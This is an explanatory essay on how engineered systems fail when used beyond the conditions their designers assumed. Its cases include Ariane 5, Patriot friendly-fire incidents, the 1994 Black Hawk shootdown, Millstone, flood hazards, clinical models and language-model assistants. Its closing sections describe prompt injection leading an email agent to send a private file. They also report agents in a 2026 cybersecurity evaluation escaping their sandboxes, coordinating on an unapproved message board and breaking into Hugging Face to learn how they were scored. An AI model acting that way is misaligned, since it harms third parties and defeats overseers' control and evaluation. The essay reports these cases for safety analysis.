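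The software ran in the inertial reference system, a unit that uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to measure the rocket's movements. Before launch, the unit has to find the directions of gravity and north. This procedure, called alignment, assumes the rocket is standing still, and its results are meaningless once the rocket moves.

On Ariane 4, the unit entered flight mode nine seconds before launch and continued alignment for another 50 seconds. The designers chose this so that the launch team could resume quickly if, in the unlikely case, the countdown was held in its last seconds. A fresh alignment would take 45 minutes or more. The launch team used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but its engineers kept it "for commonality reasons", and alignment ran for about the first 40 seconds of flight.

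The program calculated a quantity that depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity, then converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold nothing larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number became too large and the conversion failed.

The programmers had identified seven variables that might cause this kind of error and had protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%, and because they believed that each was either physically limited or had a large safety margin. *Put it in the contract*, an article on the accident, defends them by arguing that their analysis was correct for Ariane 4's trajectory, and that engineers who have proved that something cannot happen are entitled not to check for it.

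That is a reasonable defence of the original decision. But the proof, like the safety claims at the start of this account, was conditional on an $E$, in this case the flight path of one rocket. The Inquiry Board found no reference to the justification in the source code, and the volume of project documents hid the assumption from outside reviewers. Ariane 5 reused the unprotected variable without a clear statement of the condition that made it safe.

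The failed conversion did not have to destroy the rocket. The specification required the unit's computer to shut down after any such error so that an identical backup could take over. A backup works well against random faults. If each unit fails independently on one flight in 1,000, both will fail on only one flight in a million. But here both units ran the same software and measured the same motion, so both had the same error. The backup shut down first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later.

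The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from the direction of the airflow. The boosters began to tear away, which triggered self-destruction. Both guidance units had been working until their software shut them down because of a value that was not needed after lift-off.

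### The trajectory that nobody tested

The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the guidance unit's specification. Leveson, in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, calls this a "very strange decision" and notes that the Board gives no reason for it. The supplier rigorously tested the unit under environmental conditions, including some beyond those expected on Ariane 5. It did not test the unit with the new rocket's countdown and trajectory, because the specification didn't require it.

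Simulations of the complete rocket could also have revealed the fault. Engineers first planned to include the real guidance units, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead, because they considered the units fully qualified and doubted that artificial test signals would be precise enough. The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought the engineers had taken a definite risk in relying on separate qualification or on previous use in Ariane 4. After the accident, investigators fed the actual trajectory into the actual software and reproduced the failure.

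The Board attributed the accident to specification and design errors in the software. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, instead places the fault in system engineering, where the project failed to capture what the new rocket and its environment required. The events are not in dispute, and where the fault lies depends on where one draws the system boundary, as it did with the Mars lander. The flight was outside the conditions that the guidance unit's designers had assumed, but the rocket's own planned trajectory can hardly count as an unexpected environment for the rocket as a whole.

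The choice of diagnosis does affect the remedy. According to the European Space Agency's statement *Ariane 501* (1996), engineers would switch off alignment after lift-off, stop the processor from shutting down when it detected a fault, and run real trajectories through the unit's electronics. Switching off alignment removes this fault. Running the trajectories could also reveal other assumptions left over from Ariane 4, so it is the more important change if Le Lann's diagnosis is right. The Board also wanted engineers to search all the flight software for implicit assumptions about the values it would receive.

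### The Tornado in 2003

By the Iraq war of 2003, the Patriot had become much better at defending against missiles. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it protected, probably successfully each time, but it also shot down two friendly aircraft.

The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait early on 23 March. As the aircraft began its descent, a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar) heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen.

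The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot's classification criteria were "very broad" because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The inquiry thought they should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq. Crew training also concentrated on generic threats and gave less attention to Iraqi ones or to spotting false alarms.

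Other factors contributed besides the broad criteria. The Tornado's identification equipment should have answered the battery's signal and shown that the aircraft was friendly, but it had a fault that the aircrew didn't know about. The battery lacked the codes for a second identification method. Its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery crew could see little of the wider air picture. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the battery crew had followed existing procedures.

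The Patriot's criteria determined what the battery might shoot at, and each additional type of missile they covered could make more friendly flights look hostile. Criteria that covered every missile in the world were therefore less cautious than they seem. The designers of a nuclear plant's defences also try to cover every attack that a capable adversary could mount, but a stronger fence seldom harms the staff inside it.

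How much this matters depends on how many friendly aircraft and enemy missiles are in the air. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine ballistic missile engagements among about 41,000 coalition flights. If the system wrongly classified one friendly flight in 10,000 as hostile, there would be about four false targets and nine real ones, so nearly a third of the targets would be friendly. With 900 enemy missiles, the same error rate would make less than 1% of the targets friendly. The pneumonia model had the same problem when it moved to a clinic with fewer ill patients.

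The panel concluded that the Patriot's largely automatic operation, which would be needed against heavy missile attacks, was "a poor match" for this war. Friendly aircraft accounted for 18% of Patriot engagements, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls a contractor's engineer telling him that the control logic for the Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Commanders would accept a high risk of mistakes in a nuclear war. The Patriot operates lower down, where there are many more objects and they are harder to tell apart. When the Army introduced the Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. Engaging Scuds in 1991 required faster reactions than people could manage unaided, and afterwards the Army came to trust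 the mode too much.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army's laboratory, had warned about this in an unpublished 1992 paper. His account warrants some care because it is personal and the Army ignored his advice. However, the Defense Science Board also found that the system was too automatic for the conditions and recommended giving operators more control.

A precaution taken after the loss of the Tornado contributed to the second loss. Commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that someone could check again before firing. Radar interference then produced a false missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so one of them fired as soon as its launcher was ready. The missile destroyed a US Navy F-18. As with the improved clock conversion in 1991, people had changed one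 part of the system without working out how the change would affect the rest.

### How much of a good record carries over

Past success made all of these decisions easier to accept. A record of safe use is still evidence where the old and new environments overlap and the software and its task are unchanged. Leveson therefore slightly overstates the case in arguing that software's safe use in another environment "provides no information about its safety in the current one". Ariane 4's flights showed that the guidance software could cope with horizontal velocities in Ariane 4's range, but gave no evidence that it could cope with the much higher values on Ariane 5.

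But engineers have to compare the two environments quantity by quantity to find the overlap, and people often reuse a system partly to avoid this kind of work. So even a weaker version of the argument supports Leveson's practical conclusion that reused software needs a new safety analysis.

Even when a new environment presents only familiar demands, it can present them in different proportions, which makes the old reliability figures invalid (Fenelon, Kelly and McDermid, *Safety Cases for Software Application Reuse*). Failed identification equipment on aircraft is a familiar problem, and training exercises had shown well before 2003 that the equipment performed poorly. With 41,000 flights and about 60 Patriot units, even very rare errors were likely to matter.

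Fenelon and colleagues propose a way to reuse the old safety case. For each change, engineers identify the claims it affects and check whether those claims still hold. If they do, the engineers record why the change is benign. If not, the engineers make a further change or provide more evidence, then examine that response in the same way.

One example is a reactor that shuts down automatically at a set temperature, which the operator wants to raise by one degree. If only one number in the compiled program changes, the old software tests still apply. But a change from 127 to 128 might lead the compiler to produce different instructions, which would require more tests. Physicists must also confirm that the reactor itself is safe at the higher temperature.

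The Patriot's programmers needed this repeated check in 1991. They had made the clock conversion more accurate to handle faster targets, and that change should have prompted someone to ask which other calculations used the clock. For Ariane 5, the check would have worked only if engineers knew that the safety argument relied on a limit to horizontal velocity. An assumption register, a maintained list of such assumptions, would have made this dependence easier to find.

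The three failures also differed in how much warning came before them. The Patriot's timing error in 1991 grew steadily, and Israeli recorders showed it well before it was large enough to make the system lose a target. Regular reboots within a stated maximum running time would have controlled the error even before the corrected software arrived. The Army later ran an endurance test to look for other problems of this kind. On Ariane 5, guidance worked normally until a value exceeded 32,767 and then stopped almost at once, so engineers would have had to find the fault before launch.

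The Tornado, like any friendly aircraft with faulty identification equipment, ran some risk on each flight of being mistaken for a missile, without any single quantity having to pass a limit. Many such aircraft could land safely before one was shot down. Tighter criteria would have reduced that risk but increased the chance of missing a weapon that Iraq was not known to have.

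## Slow change in working practice and surroundings

The Patriot's move to the Gulf and Ariane 5's first flight each had a date, so engineers could have reviewed the old limits beforehand. Often the change has no date, because people alter the way they work a little at a time, or keep working as before while their surroundings change. After some years the system is outside its operating envelope, although nobody decided to take it there.

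### Pressure towards the boundary

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) explains changes in working practice by treating everyday work as movement inside a space with three edges. At the first edge the company goes out of business, at the second the staff have more work than they will accept, and at the third the work stops being safe. Procedures never settle every detail, so people try small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the jostling of molecules in a gas. Managers favour variations that save money, which move work away from the first edge, and staff favour those that save effort, which move it away from the second. Both preferences therefore push work towards the limit of safety.

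Rasmussen gives no equation for this, but a very simple one shows what it implies. Suppose a crew starts with a safety margin $m$ and, apart from random ups and downs, loses $v$ of it each month. The average time until the margin is gone is

$$\bar{t} = \frac{m}{v}$$

If the margin is an hour of waiting time and the crew trims a minute a month, the margin lasts five years on average. A two-hour margin would last ten, so widening the margin delays its loss but doesn't stop the trimming. Rasmussen is more pessimistic and expects people to adapt to the wider margin and use it up, citing anti-lock brakes as an example.

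Layers of protection make the change hard to see. Two inspectors might check the same valve, which someone leaves in the wrong position about once in 1,000 shifts. If one inspector stops checking, she saves ten minutes every shift, and her colleague still catches the mistake. But the colleague can stop for the same reason. Rasmussen concludes that layered defences tend to decay where cost pressure dominates, and that whether one person's shortcut is safe depends on the shortcuts other people have taken.

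One of Rasmussen's examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*. Separate departments made decisions about the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers and transfer to Zeebrugge, each trying to run its own part economically. None could easily see how the decisions combined. Rasmussen argues more generally that if a precaution had prevented the immediate trigger of such an accident, another trigger would very likely have set it off later. This is plausible but difficult to test, because it is a claim about accidents that did not happen.

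Departing from a procedure isn't always a bad sign. Rasmussen points out that people practically never follow rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by doing so. Even nuclear operators repeatedly modify their instructions, often for sensible reasons of workload and timing. A departure matters much more if the procedure was protecting an envelope assumption, and staff may have no way of knowing which procedures do. Rasmussen's earlier paper, *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, had already called for the preconditions of safe operation to be stated more explicitly and communicated better to operators. By 1997 he thought the most promising approach was to make the boundaries visible and let people learn to cope near them. Safety campaigns also counter the pressure to economise, but only while they continue.

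### Practical drift and the Black Hawks

Scott Snook, a US Army officer, developed the idea of practical drift in *Friendly Fire* (2000), a book about the loss of two American helicopters over Iraq. Planners write rules for a whole operation assuming that any unit may depend on any other. On most days the units work separately, and some rules take effort without any obvious local benefit, so each unit settles into habits that suit its own task. This causes trouble on the rare day when the units do depend on each other, because each expects the others to be following the written rules.

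Snook's account assumes less pressure than Rasmussen's. It doesn't require anyone to be cutting costs, and each unit's habits might be safe if the other units knew about them.

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters patrolling the no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. The helicopters belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, in which a coalition protected Kurdish refugees and kept Iraqi aircraft out of the zone. The crew of an AWACS, an aircraft that tracks and directs others by radar, was supporting both flights and knew the helicopters were in the area.

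The written rules required fighters to search the zone before any other coalition aircraft entered. Leveson, Allen and Storey report in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* that the helicopters had an official exception because they flew so often to Zakhu, a town just inside the zone. Nobody had told the fighter pilots about the exception.

The helicopter crews also stayed on the radio frequency for aircraft travelling to the zone. The operation's commander later testified that he had understood this to be a safety measure, since the Black Hawks lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios. The fighters' orders told pilots to turn off the anti-jamming mode when talking to several other types of aircraft that lacked it, but the list left out Black Hawks, so the two groups could not have talked even on the same frequency.

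The AWACS crew regarded the Black Hawk helicopters as separate from the main air operation, and did not routinely monitor their flights or pass on information about them. The daily flight orders also gave little detail about the helicopters. The F-15 pilots twice reported unknown radar contacts, and nobody on the AWACS told them the contacts might be friendly.

Each fighter pilot then made one pass to look at the helicopters, too fast and too far away to have much chance of seeing their markings. The Black Hawks carried extra fuel tanks on their wings, which made them resemble the Russian-built Hinds that Iraq flew. The pilots' training pictures of Black Hawks didn't show these tanks. The lead pilot identified the helicopters as Hinds and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "tally two", meaning that he saw two helicopters, and the lead pilot took this as agreement.

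GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) corrects one part of the original accident report. The Black Hawks were transmitting the identification code meant for use outside the zone, and the president of the accident board blamed this for the lack of an electronic reply to the fighters. But a later Air Force analysis indicated that some of the fighters' signals should have produced a reply regardless of the code, with no explanation found for why they didn't.

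Only part of this seems to have been drift. The helicopters' exception was an official decision, and the failure was in not telling the fighter pilots. The AWACS crew's habit of ignoring the helicopters fits Snook's description of drift better, as does the accident board's finding that some aircrews had an oversimplified understanding of the rules for opening fire. The misidentification was a mistake made on the day, though poor training made it more likely. An Air Force task force emphasised the errors of the AWACS crew and the fighter pilots and found no sign of a larger Air Force problem. The accident board's account began with unclear guidance from the operation's headquarters. One official counted more than 130 mistakes, which gave both explanations some support.

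Before the shootdown, Provide Comfort had flown for over 1,000 days and 50,000 hours without a major accident. But even if the chance of a major accident had been one in 1,000 each day, there would have been about a 37% chance of going 1,000 days without one. The record therefore could not show whether the operation was very safe or likely to have a major accident about every three years.

Another sign came about a week earlier, when F-15 pilots at first ignored an instruction to break off an intercept. The director of operations had reminded pilots to report to the commander's representative aboard the AWACS, but on 14 April they again failed to do so. Leveson and colleagues also mention testimony that helicopter pilots had complained in October 1993 that fighters locked radar onto them too often. The helicopter pilots had asked for a way to talk to the fighters, but got suitable radios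 only after the shootdown.

### Fuel unloading at Millstone

At the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut, staff exceeded a written limit for 17 years without an accident. To refuel a reactor, operators shut it down and move fuel into a pool of water. The fuel gives off less heat over time, so a longer wait leaves less for the pool's cooling system to remove. Unit 1's safety analysis assumed operators would wait 150 hours before unloading part of the core and 250 hours before unloading all of it.

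The NRC's *EA-96-151* (1999), a notice of violation, says that staff began unloading the whole core too soon in ten refuelling outages between 1974 and 1991, and in seven of them before even 150 hours had passed. They also unloaded part of the core too soon in one other outage. Nobody had analysed whether the pool could handle the extra heat.

The staff provided extra cooling by connecting the reactor's shutdown cooling system to the pool. The safety analysis had included this extra cooling for when the whole core was in the pool, but from 1980 to 1991 the staff used it without a written procedure. In most of the outages the heat exceeded what the pool's own heat exchangers were designed to remove, but the combined systems always kept the water at or below its design temperature. The NRC accepted that there had been no actual safety consequences, but objected that staff had run the combined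 systems in an uncontrolled and potentially less reliable way.

The violation concerned the waiting time, not the routine unloading of the whole core. The safety analysis called such unloading "abnormal" or an "emergency", but the NRC decided that these words did not commit the company to any limit on how often it did so. Most US plants unloaded the whole core routinely, and the NRC encouraged the practice because it reduced risks during shutdown. The waiting time is also easier to check than whether an unloading was "abnormal", because anyone with the outage log can compare the actual wait with 250 hours.

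The company had a good opportunity to make this comparison in 1988, when it requested to store more fuel in the pool. Its engineers calculated the heat from fuel unloaded after 150 and 250 hours, but no one who prepared or reviewed the request asked whether staff waited that long. The calculation was meant to represent the worst conditions in the pool, yet most actual unloadings had been more demanding.

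In 1995 the company asked for permission to treat whole-core unloading as normal, and a petition opposed the request. The NRC granted the request under a licence condition that restricted how the company could unload the core and required the company to update the description of the design basis. The NRC then checked every other operating reactor in the country.

Its 1999 notice found that the company had shown "careless disregard" for the rules but imposed no fine. Most of the violations were too old, Unit 1 had closed for good, and the company had replaced almost all its managers. Wider failings at Millstone had already led to a $2.1 million penalty in 1997 and kept all three reactors idle for about two years.

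### Whether drift is visible only in hindsight

A sceptic can reasonably object that drift is a story people tell after an accident. Investigators look hard for broken rules, and since people break rules everywhere, they will find some. Write $D$ for the discovery of drift and $A$ for an accident. The strength of the evidence linking them depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid \text{no } A)}$$

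Suppose investigators find drift after every accident, but would also find it in 95% of workplaces without one if they looked as hard. Drift is then only about 1.05 times as common in workplaces that had an accident, so finding it there is almost no evidence that it caused the accident. Accident reports can't show how common drift is in workplaces without accidents, because they rarely examine them.

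After Millstone, the NRC (1996) surveyed refuelling at 110 reactors, comparing operating practice at each one with the conditions in its licence. The operators of fifteen reactors at nine sites, including Millstone 1, had to change either their practice or their licensing documents. The NRC took this as a sign that some had previously unloaded whole cores in ways their licences did not cover. At several plants, procedures only weakly controlled how long operators waited before unloading.

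The staff decided in advance what to measure and applied the same test to reactors that had not had an accident. The survey therefore answers part of the objection, by showing that this kind of drift can be measured and that about one reactor in seven had it. It does not show that drift causes accidents. The NRC concluded that the existing fuel pools posed no undue risk and noted that safety margins varied from plant to plant. A reactor that exceeded a cautious limit could therefore have been safer than one that stayed within a generous limit.

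The survey also found 18 reactors at ten sites where the main safety document was out of date even though the regulator had approved the newer conditions elsewhere. This is a milder problem, but staff who consulted the document would have checked their work against the wrong limits.

Drift over northern Iraq could have left similar traces. Someone could have counted how often AWACS crews lost track of helicopters or fighters locked their radar onto friendly aircraft. The October 1993 complaint suggests that the helicopter pilots had noticed the radar locks. It is weaker evidence than the NRC's survey because it comes from testimony given after the accident, when everyone knew which complaint had mattered.

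### Floods above the design basis

A plant can also leave its envelope even if its staff follow every procedure. In March 2012, a year after the Fukushima accident, the NRC asked all US power reactor operators to recalculate their flood hazards with the methods used for new plants. The NRC's *Treatment of Reevaluated Flood Hazard Information* (2019) gives the results for 58 sites.

| Result by August 2019 | Sites |
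|---|---|
| Every re-evaluated flood within the design basis | 6 |
| Focused evaluation needed | 43 |
| Fuller integrated assessment needed | 6 |
| Further work deferred because of planned closure | 3 |

Excluding the deferred sites, 49 of 55 sites (89%) had at least one flood estimate that their design basis did not cover. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* mentions only the six plants that did integrated assessments, which could make the problem seem rare. The focused evaluations dealt with heavy rain falling directly on the site and whether a plant's existing margin was enough for other floods.

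The older flood estimates came from older data and methods, so the 89% does not mean that floods had become worse at nearly every plant. The NRC's *Final Supporting Statement for Request for Information Pursuant to 10 CFR 50.54(f)* explains that the required protection depended partly on when a plant got its licence. The NRC had never comprehensively reset the design bases of existing plants to match current knowledge. Some of the difference may come from real changes in rainfall, rivers or the sea, but the count of sites cannot show how much.

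The new estimates did not automatically become the new design basis either. In January 2019 the NRC's commissioners rejected a general requirement for plants to prepare their emergency measures for the re-evaluated floods, and chose to consider each plant separately. By August the staff had decided that 47 sites needed no further regulatory action. The staff had finished reviewing all the focused and integrated assessments by January 2021, according to the NRC's *Post Fukushima Flooding and Seismic Hazard Reevaluation Status* (2021). GAO reports that the NRC did not identify a need to require plant modifications based on this work.

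Some operators did make improvements or formally commit to making them, and the NRC took these into account. At Point Beach in Wisconsin, for example, the operator protected the exhaust stacks of an emergency diesel generator so that heavy rain would not disable it. A separate order in 2012 had also required every plant to prepare backup equipment for disasters beyond its design basis. Still, the flood estimate in a plant's design basis could now be older and lower than a recent one in its files.

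GAO's wider complaint is that the NRC estimates future natural hazards from historical data, without using climate projections for the site. Licence renewal involves a review of ageing equipment but no new hazard assessment. By January 2024, 49 of the 54 operating plants had renewed their original 40-year licences, so most plants operate on hazard assessments more than 40 years old. NRC officials say that conservative assumptions, safety margins and multiple layers of protection are enough to cover the risk.

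A worked example shows what a changing hazard can do to such a margin. The usual calculation assumes the same annual chance of a flood throughout the plant's life. If the chance in year $t$ is $p_t$, and the years are still independent, the chance of at least one such flood in $n$ years is

$$1-\prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-p_t)$$

Suppose a 10,000-year flood becomes a 1,000-year flood after 20 years. The chance of at least one such flood in 40 years rises from 0.4% to about 2.2%, and nearly all of that risk falls in the last 20 years. The height of the sea wall hasn't changed, and the first 20 years without such a flood would have given the operator no reason to suspect a problem.

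The NRC has had a standing process since 2017 for collecting new information about natural hazards and judging whether it matters to a particular plant. GAO reported that the process had not led to any regulatory action. This could mean either that the margins were adequate or that the test for action was too demanding.

### When the patients change

The pneumonia model raised mostly false alarms when it moved to a clinic with fewer ill patients. A model that never leaves its hospital can have the same problem if the patients change. Let $\pi$ be the prevalence, the proportion of patients who have the condition. The model's sensitivity, $s$, is the proportion of ill patients it flags, and its specificity, $c$, is the proportion of healthy patients it correctly leaves alone. The proportion of alarms that are right is

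$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi+(1-c)(1-\pi)}$$

If a model has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, a fall in prevalence from 20% to 2% reduces the proportion of its alarms that are correct from 67% to 14%.

This could happen because an outbreak ends or because people change how they use the model, for instance by extending it from intensive care to every ward. Nurses who find that six alarms in seven are false may also start to respond more slowly, and no test of the model itself would reveal that change.

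The total number of alarms falls from 240 to 114 per 1,000 patients. If sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, staff can calculate the new prevalence from the new total. But a model that had begun to miss ill patients would also raise fewer alarms, so someone has to check the patients it did not flag. Statistical tests can detect many such changes, though they can't always identify the cause.

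Predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has been a prominent use for models of this kind. In 2021, Wong and colleagues published a test of a sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of hospital record software, on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model was much worse than Epic had reported at distinguishing patients who developed sepsis from those who did not. The study's main measure was the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. This does not depend on how many patients have sepsis, so a difference in prevalence would not by itself explain the gap. Differences in the patients themselves, in how the hospital recorded its data or in how researchers defined sepsis could all affect the measure.

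Changes in medical practice can alter what a model's data mean. Suppose doctors order a certain blood test only when they suspect an infection, and a model learns to treat the order as a warning sign. If the hospital then starts testing everyone on admission, the change may improve care, but the order becomes almost useless as a sign of infection.

A useful model can make its own correct predictions look wrong. If an alarm leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, the hospital's records may count the alarm as false. Retraining the model on those records could stop it from raising alarms for patients like those it had helped most.

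### The school in Minab

Stored facts can also go out of date, which may have contributed to a strike on a school in Minab that killed about 120 children during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Maven, an AI-enabled military system from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours during the war. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and blame the school strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

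The press accounts and Palantir's denial could both be correct. Software can process a target record exactly as designed even when the record is years out of date. As with the Mars lander, the outdated record is a fault in the system only if the system is taken to include the people and procedures that keep its records current.

The strikes covered a thousand targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. If 1% of the records were out of date, ten of those targets would be wrong. To decide between the explanations for Minab, investigators would need to know when someone last checked the site's record and whether the people who approved the strike could see that date.

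## Assumptions that language models and agents outgrow

A hospital has to set up a sepsis model in each new ward, which gives someone a chance to check the old limits. A chatbot's user, however, can take it outside the conditions it was tested under just by typing more messages. Companies also run language models as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or an email account. Long conversations and agent tasks have both broken assumptions that the tests relied on.

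### Short exchanges

Most tests of language models consist of one question and one answer. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in "common, short exchanges", and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

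Long conversations would be riskier even if safeguards didn't degrade. Suppose the safeguards fail on one message in 1,000, wherever it comes in the conversation. A conversation of three messages then has a 0.3% chance of at least one failure, and a conversation of 300 messages has a 26% chance. If the failure rate also rises during the conversation, as OpenAI describes, 26% is too low.

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI reported that unsatisfactory responses had since fallen by 65–80%. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI also reported over 95% reliability in longer, more challenging conversations. That figure comes from the company's own tests on difficult cases, so it does not measure how often the safeguards fail for ordinary users.

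Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured a related loss in the quality of everyday work. They split 600 instructions from standard tests into pieces, covering six kinds of task such as programming and arithmetic. One problem about making 60 snowballs became five messages, and the first asked only how long it would be before Jay was ready for the snowball fight. A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The researchers tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

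When instructions were split, the models scored 39% lower on average than when they received the whole instruction at once. (The paper's introduction gives a fall from 90% to 65%, a drop of only 28%, but the individual models' results do average 39%.) Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's strongest models, wrote correct database queries 97% of the time from whole instructions and 44% from split ones.

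The researchers also varied how the pieces arrived. These are the average scores for OpenAI's GPT-4o on four of the tasks.

| How the model received the instruction | Score |
|---|---|
| Whole, in one message | 93.0 |
| All the pieces as a list, in one message | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, repeating the earlier ones each time | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then all of them again at the end | 76.6 |

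The list scored almost as well as the original instruction, so splitting the instruction had lost very little information. The same list scored 14 points lower when it came at the end of a conversation. The model again had every piece in a single message, so the conversation itself had caused the drop. Laban and colleagues found that models tend to attempt a full answer too early, guess the missing details and then rely on those guesses after the user has supplied the real ones.

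Most of the loss was in consistency. The researchers ran each conversation ten times and compared a run near the top of the range with one near the bottom. The better run's score fell by only 16%, but the gap between the two more than doubled, to about 50 points. A tester who got a good answer from a single run would therefore have learned little about the next one.

Newer models still lose accuracy in multi-turn conversations, though less severely. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, and The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports an average loss of 33%, with some models losing only 10–20% on Python programming. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents before they answer and found that accuracy generally fell, but at least one model kept nearly all its single-turn performance.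 In *MIRAGE* (2026), a test of assistants that draw on a user's past records, GPT-5's performance was almost stable as the state of the conversation changed, while Claude Haiku 4.5's became clearly worse. Developers therefore can't assume that a loss measured on one model or task will be the same on their own.

### Complete questions

In these simulations, the user always supplied every missing piece in the end. Real users may never do so, which is one reason Laban and colleagues think their figures probably understate the loss in practice.

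A medical exam question describes the relevant symptoms and history, but a patient seeking advice has to decide what to mention. Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford ran a randomised trial in which members of the public worked through written medical scenarios. Language models given the full scenario nearly always named a relevant condition. People who consulted the same models named one far less often, and no more often than people who used their usual sources.

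A person gets the right answer this way only if three things happen. They have to give the model the important details, the model has to name the condition, and they have to pick it out of the reply. Suppose that the first and last each happen 70% of the time and that the model is right 95% of the time when it has the details. The person then succeeds in

$$0.7 \times 0.95 \times 0.7 \approx 47\%$$

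of cases. The exam measures only the 95%. Even a perfect model would raise the result by just two points, to 49%.

Real patients also ask follow-up questions. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used threads of questions from real patients and scored the answers from 0 to 100. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 by the third, while the older GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. GPT-5's lead therefore shrank from 17 points to about 9, which a test of first questions alone would have missed. Follow-up questions may be harder than first ones, so the length of the conversation may not explain the whole drop.

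### One interface

People can use the same model through a company's own app, a search engine or a developer interface that lets other firms build it into their products. The company may add instructions, filters or links to reliable sources in one of these places but not another, so evidence from the app may not apply to the other products.

The accuracy of chatbots' answers to voters became a point of dispute before the US elections of November 2026. The consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, using voters' questions. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR that 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics in October were wrong or out of date. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Anthropic's Claude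 gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, compared with one in ten for ChatGPT.

Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The company had described its preparations in *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). Its analysis there of how people use Claude for politics covers the consumer app, where about 0.5% of US conversations concern elections or voting.

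The nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web interface. If so, the choice of interface explains little of the error rate. If Anthropic is right, a voter using another company's product built on Claude could still get a wrong deadline and have no way of knowing that a safeguard was missing. Testers could resolve this by asking both interfaces the same questions on the same day.

### Trusted text

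A chatbot without tools receives text only from the company that runs it and from the user, so its developers can assume that any instruction comes from one of the two. The assumption fails once the model can read web pages or email, because anyone can publish a page or send a message.

A language model processes all its input as a single sequence. Special markers separate the user's request from other text, such as a web page, and developers train the model to follow instructions only from the right places. Training makes this likely but doesn't guarantee it. An ordinary program can keep data in memory that the computer will never run as instructions, but a language model has no equivalent.

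Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email, and one message tells the assistant to send a private file to a certain address. The assistant may send it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. To cause this particular harm, the assistant must be able to read messages from strangers, open private files and send email. A developer who tested each tool separately, with harmless text, could find nothing wrong with any of them.

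A low average failure rate gives limited protection against attackers, as it does against intruders at a nuclear plant, because attackers can try many wordings and reuse the ones that work. Assessments of new models now routinely cover prompt injection in agents, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) has a section on it.

### An isolated test environment

Testers have to let a model try to break into computers to find out whether it can. They normally use a sandbox, an environment meant to keep the model away from real systems, and switch off the safeguards that might make it refuse. In the summer of 2026, several organisations disclosed that models had reached real systems during such tests.

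In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The evaluation group METR investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents were involved, each in a separate sandbox. The agents still communicated through an unapproved message board, and METR found that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation scored them.

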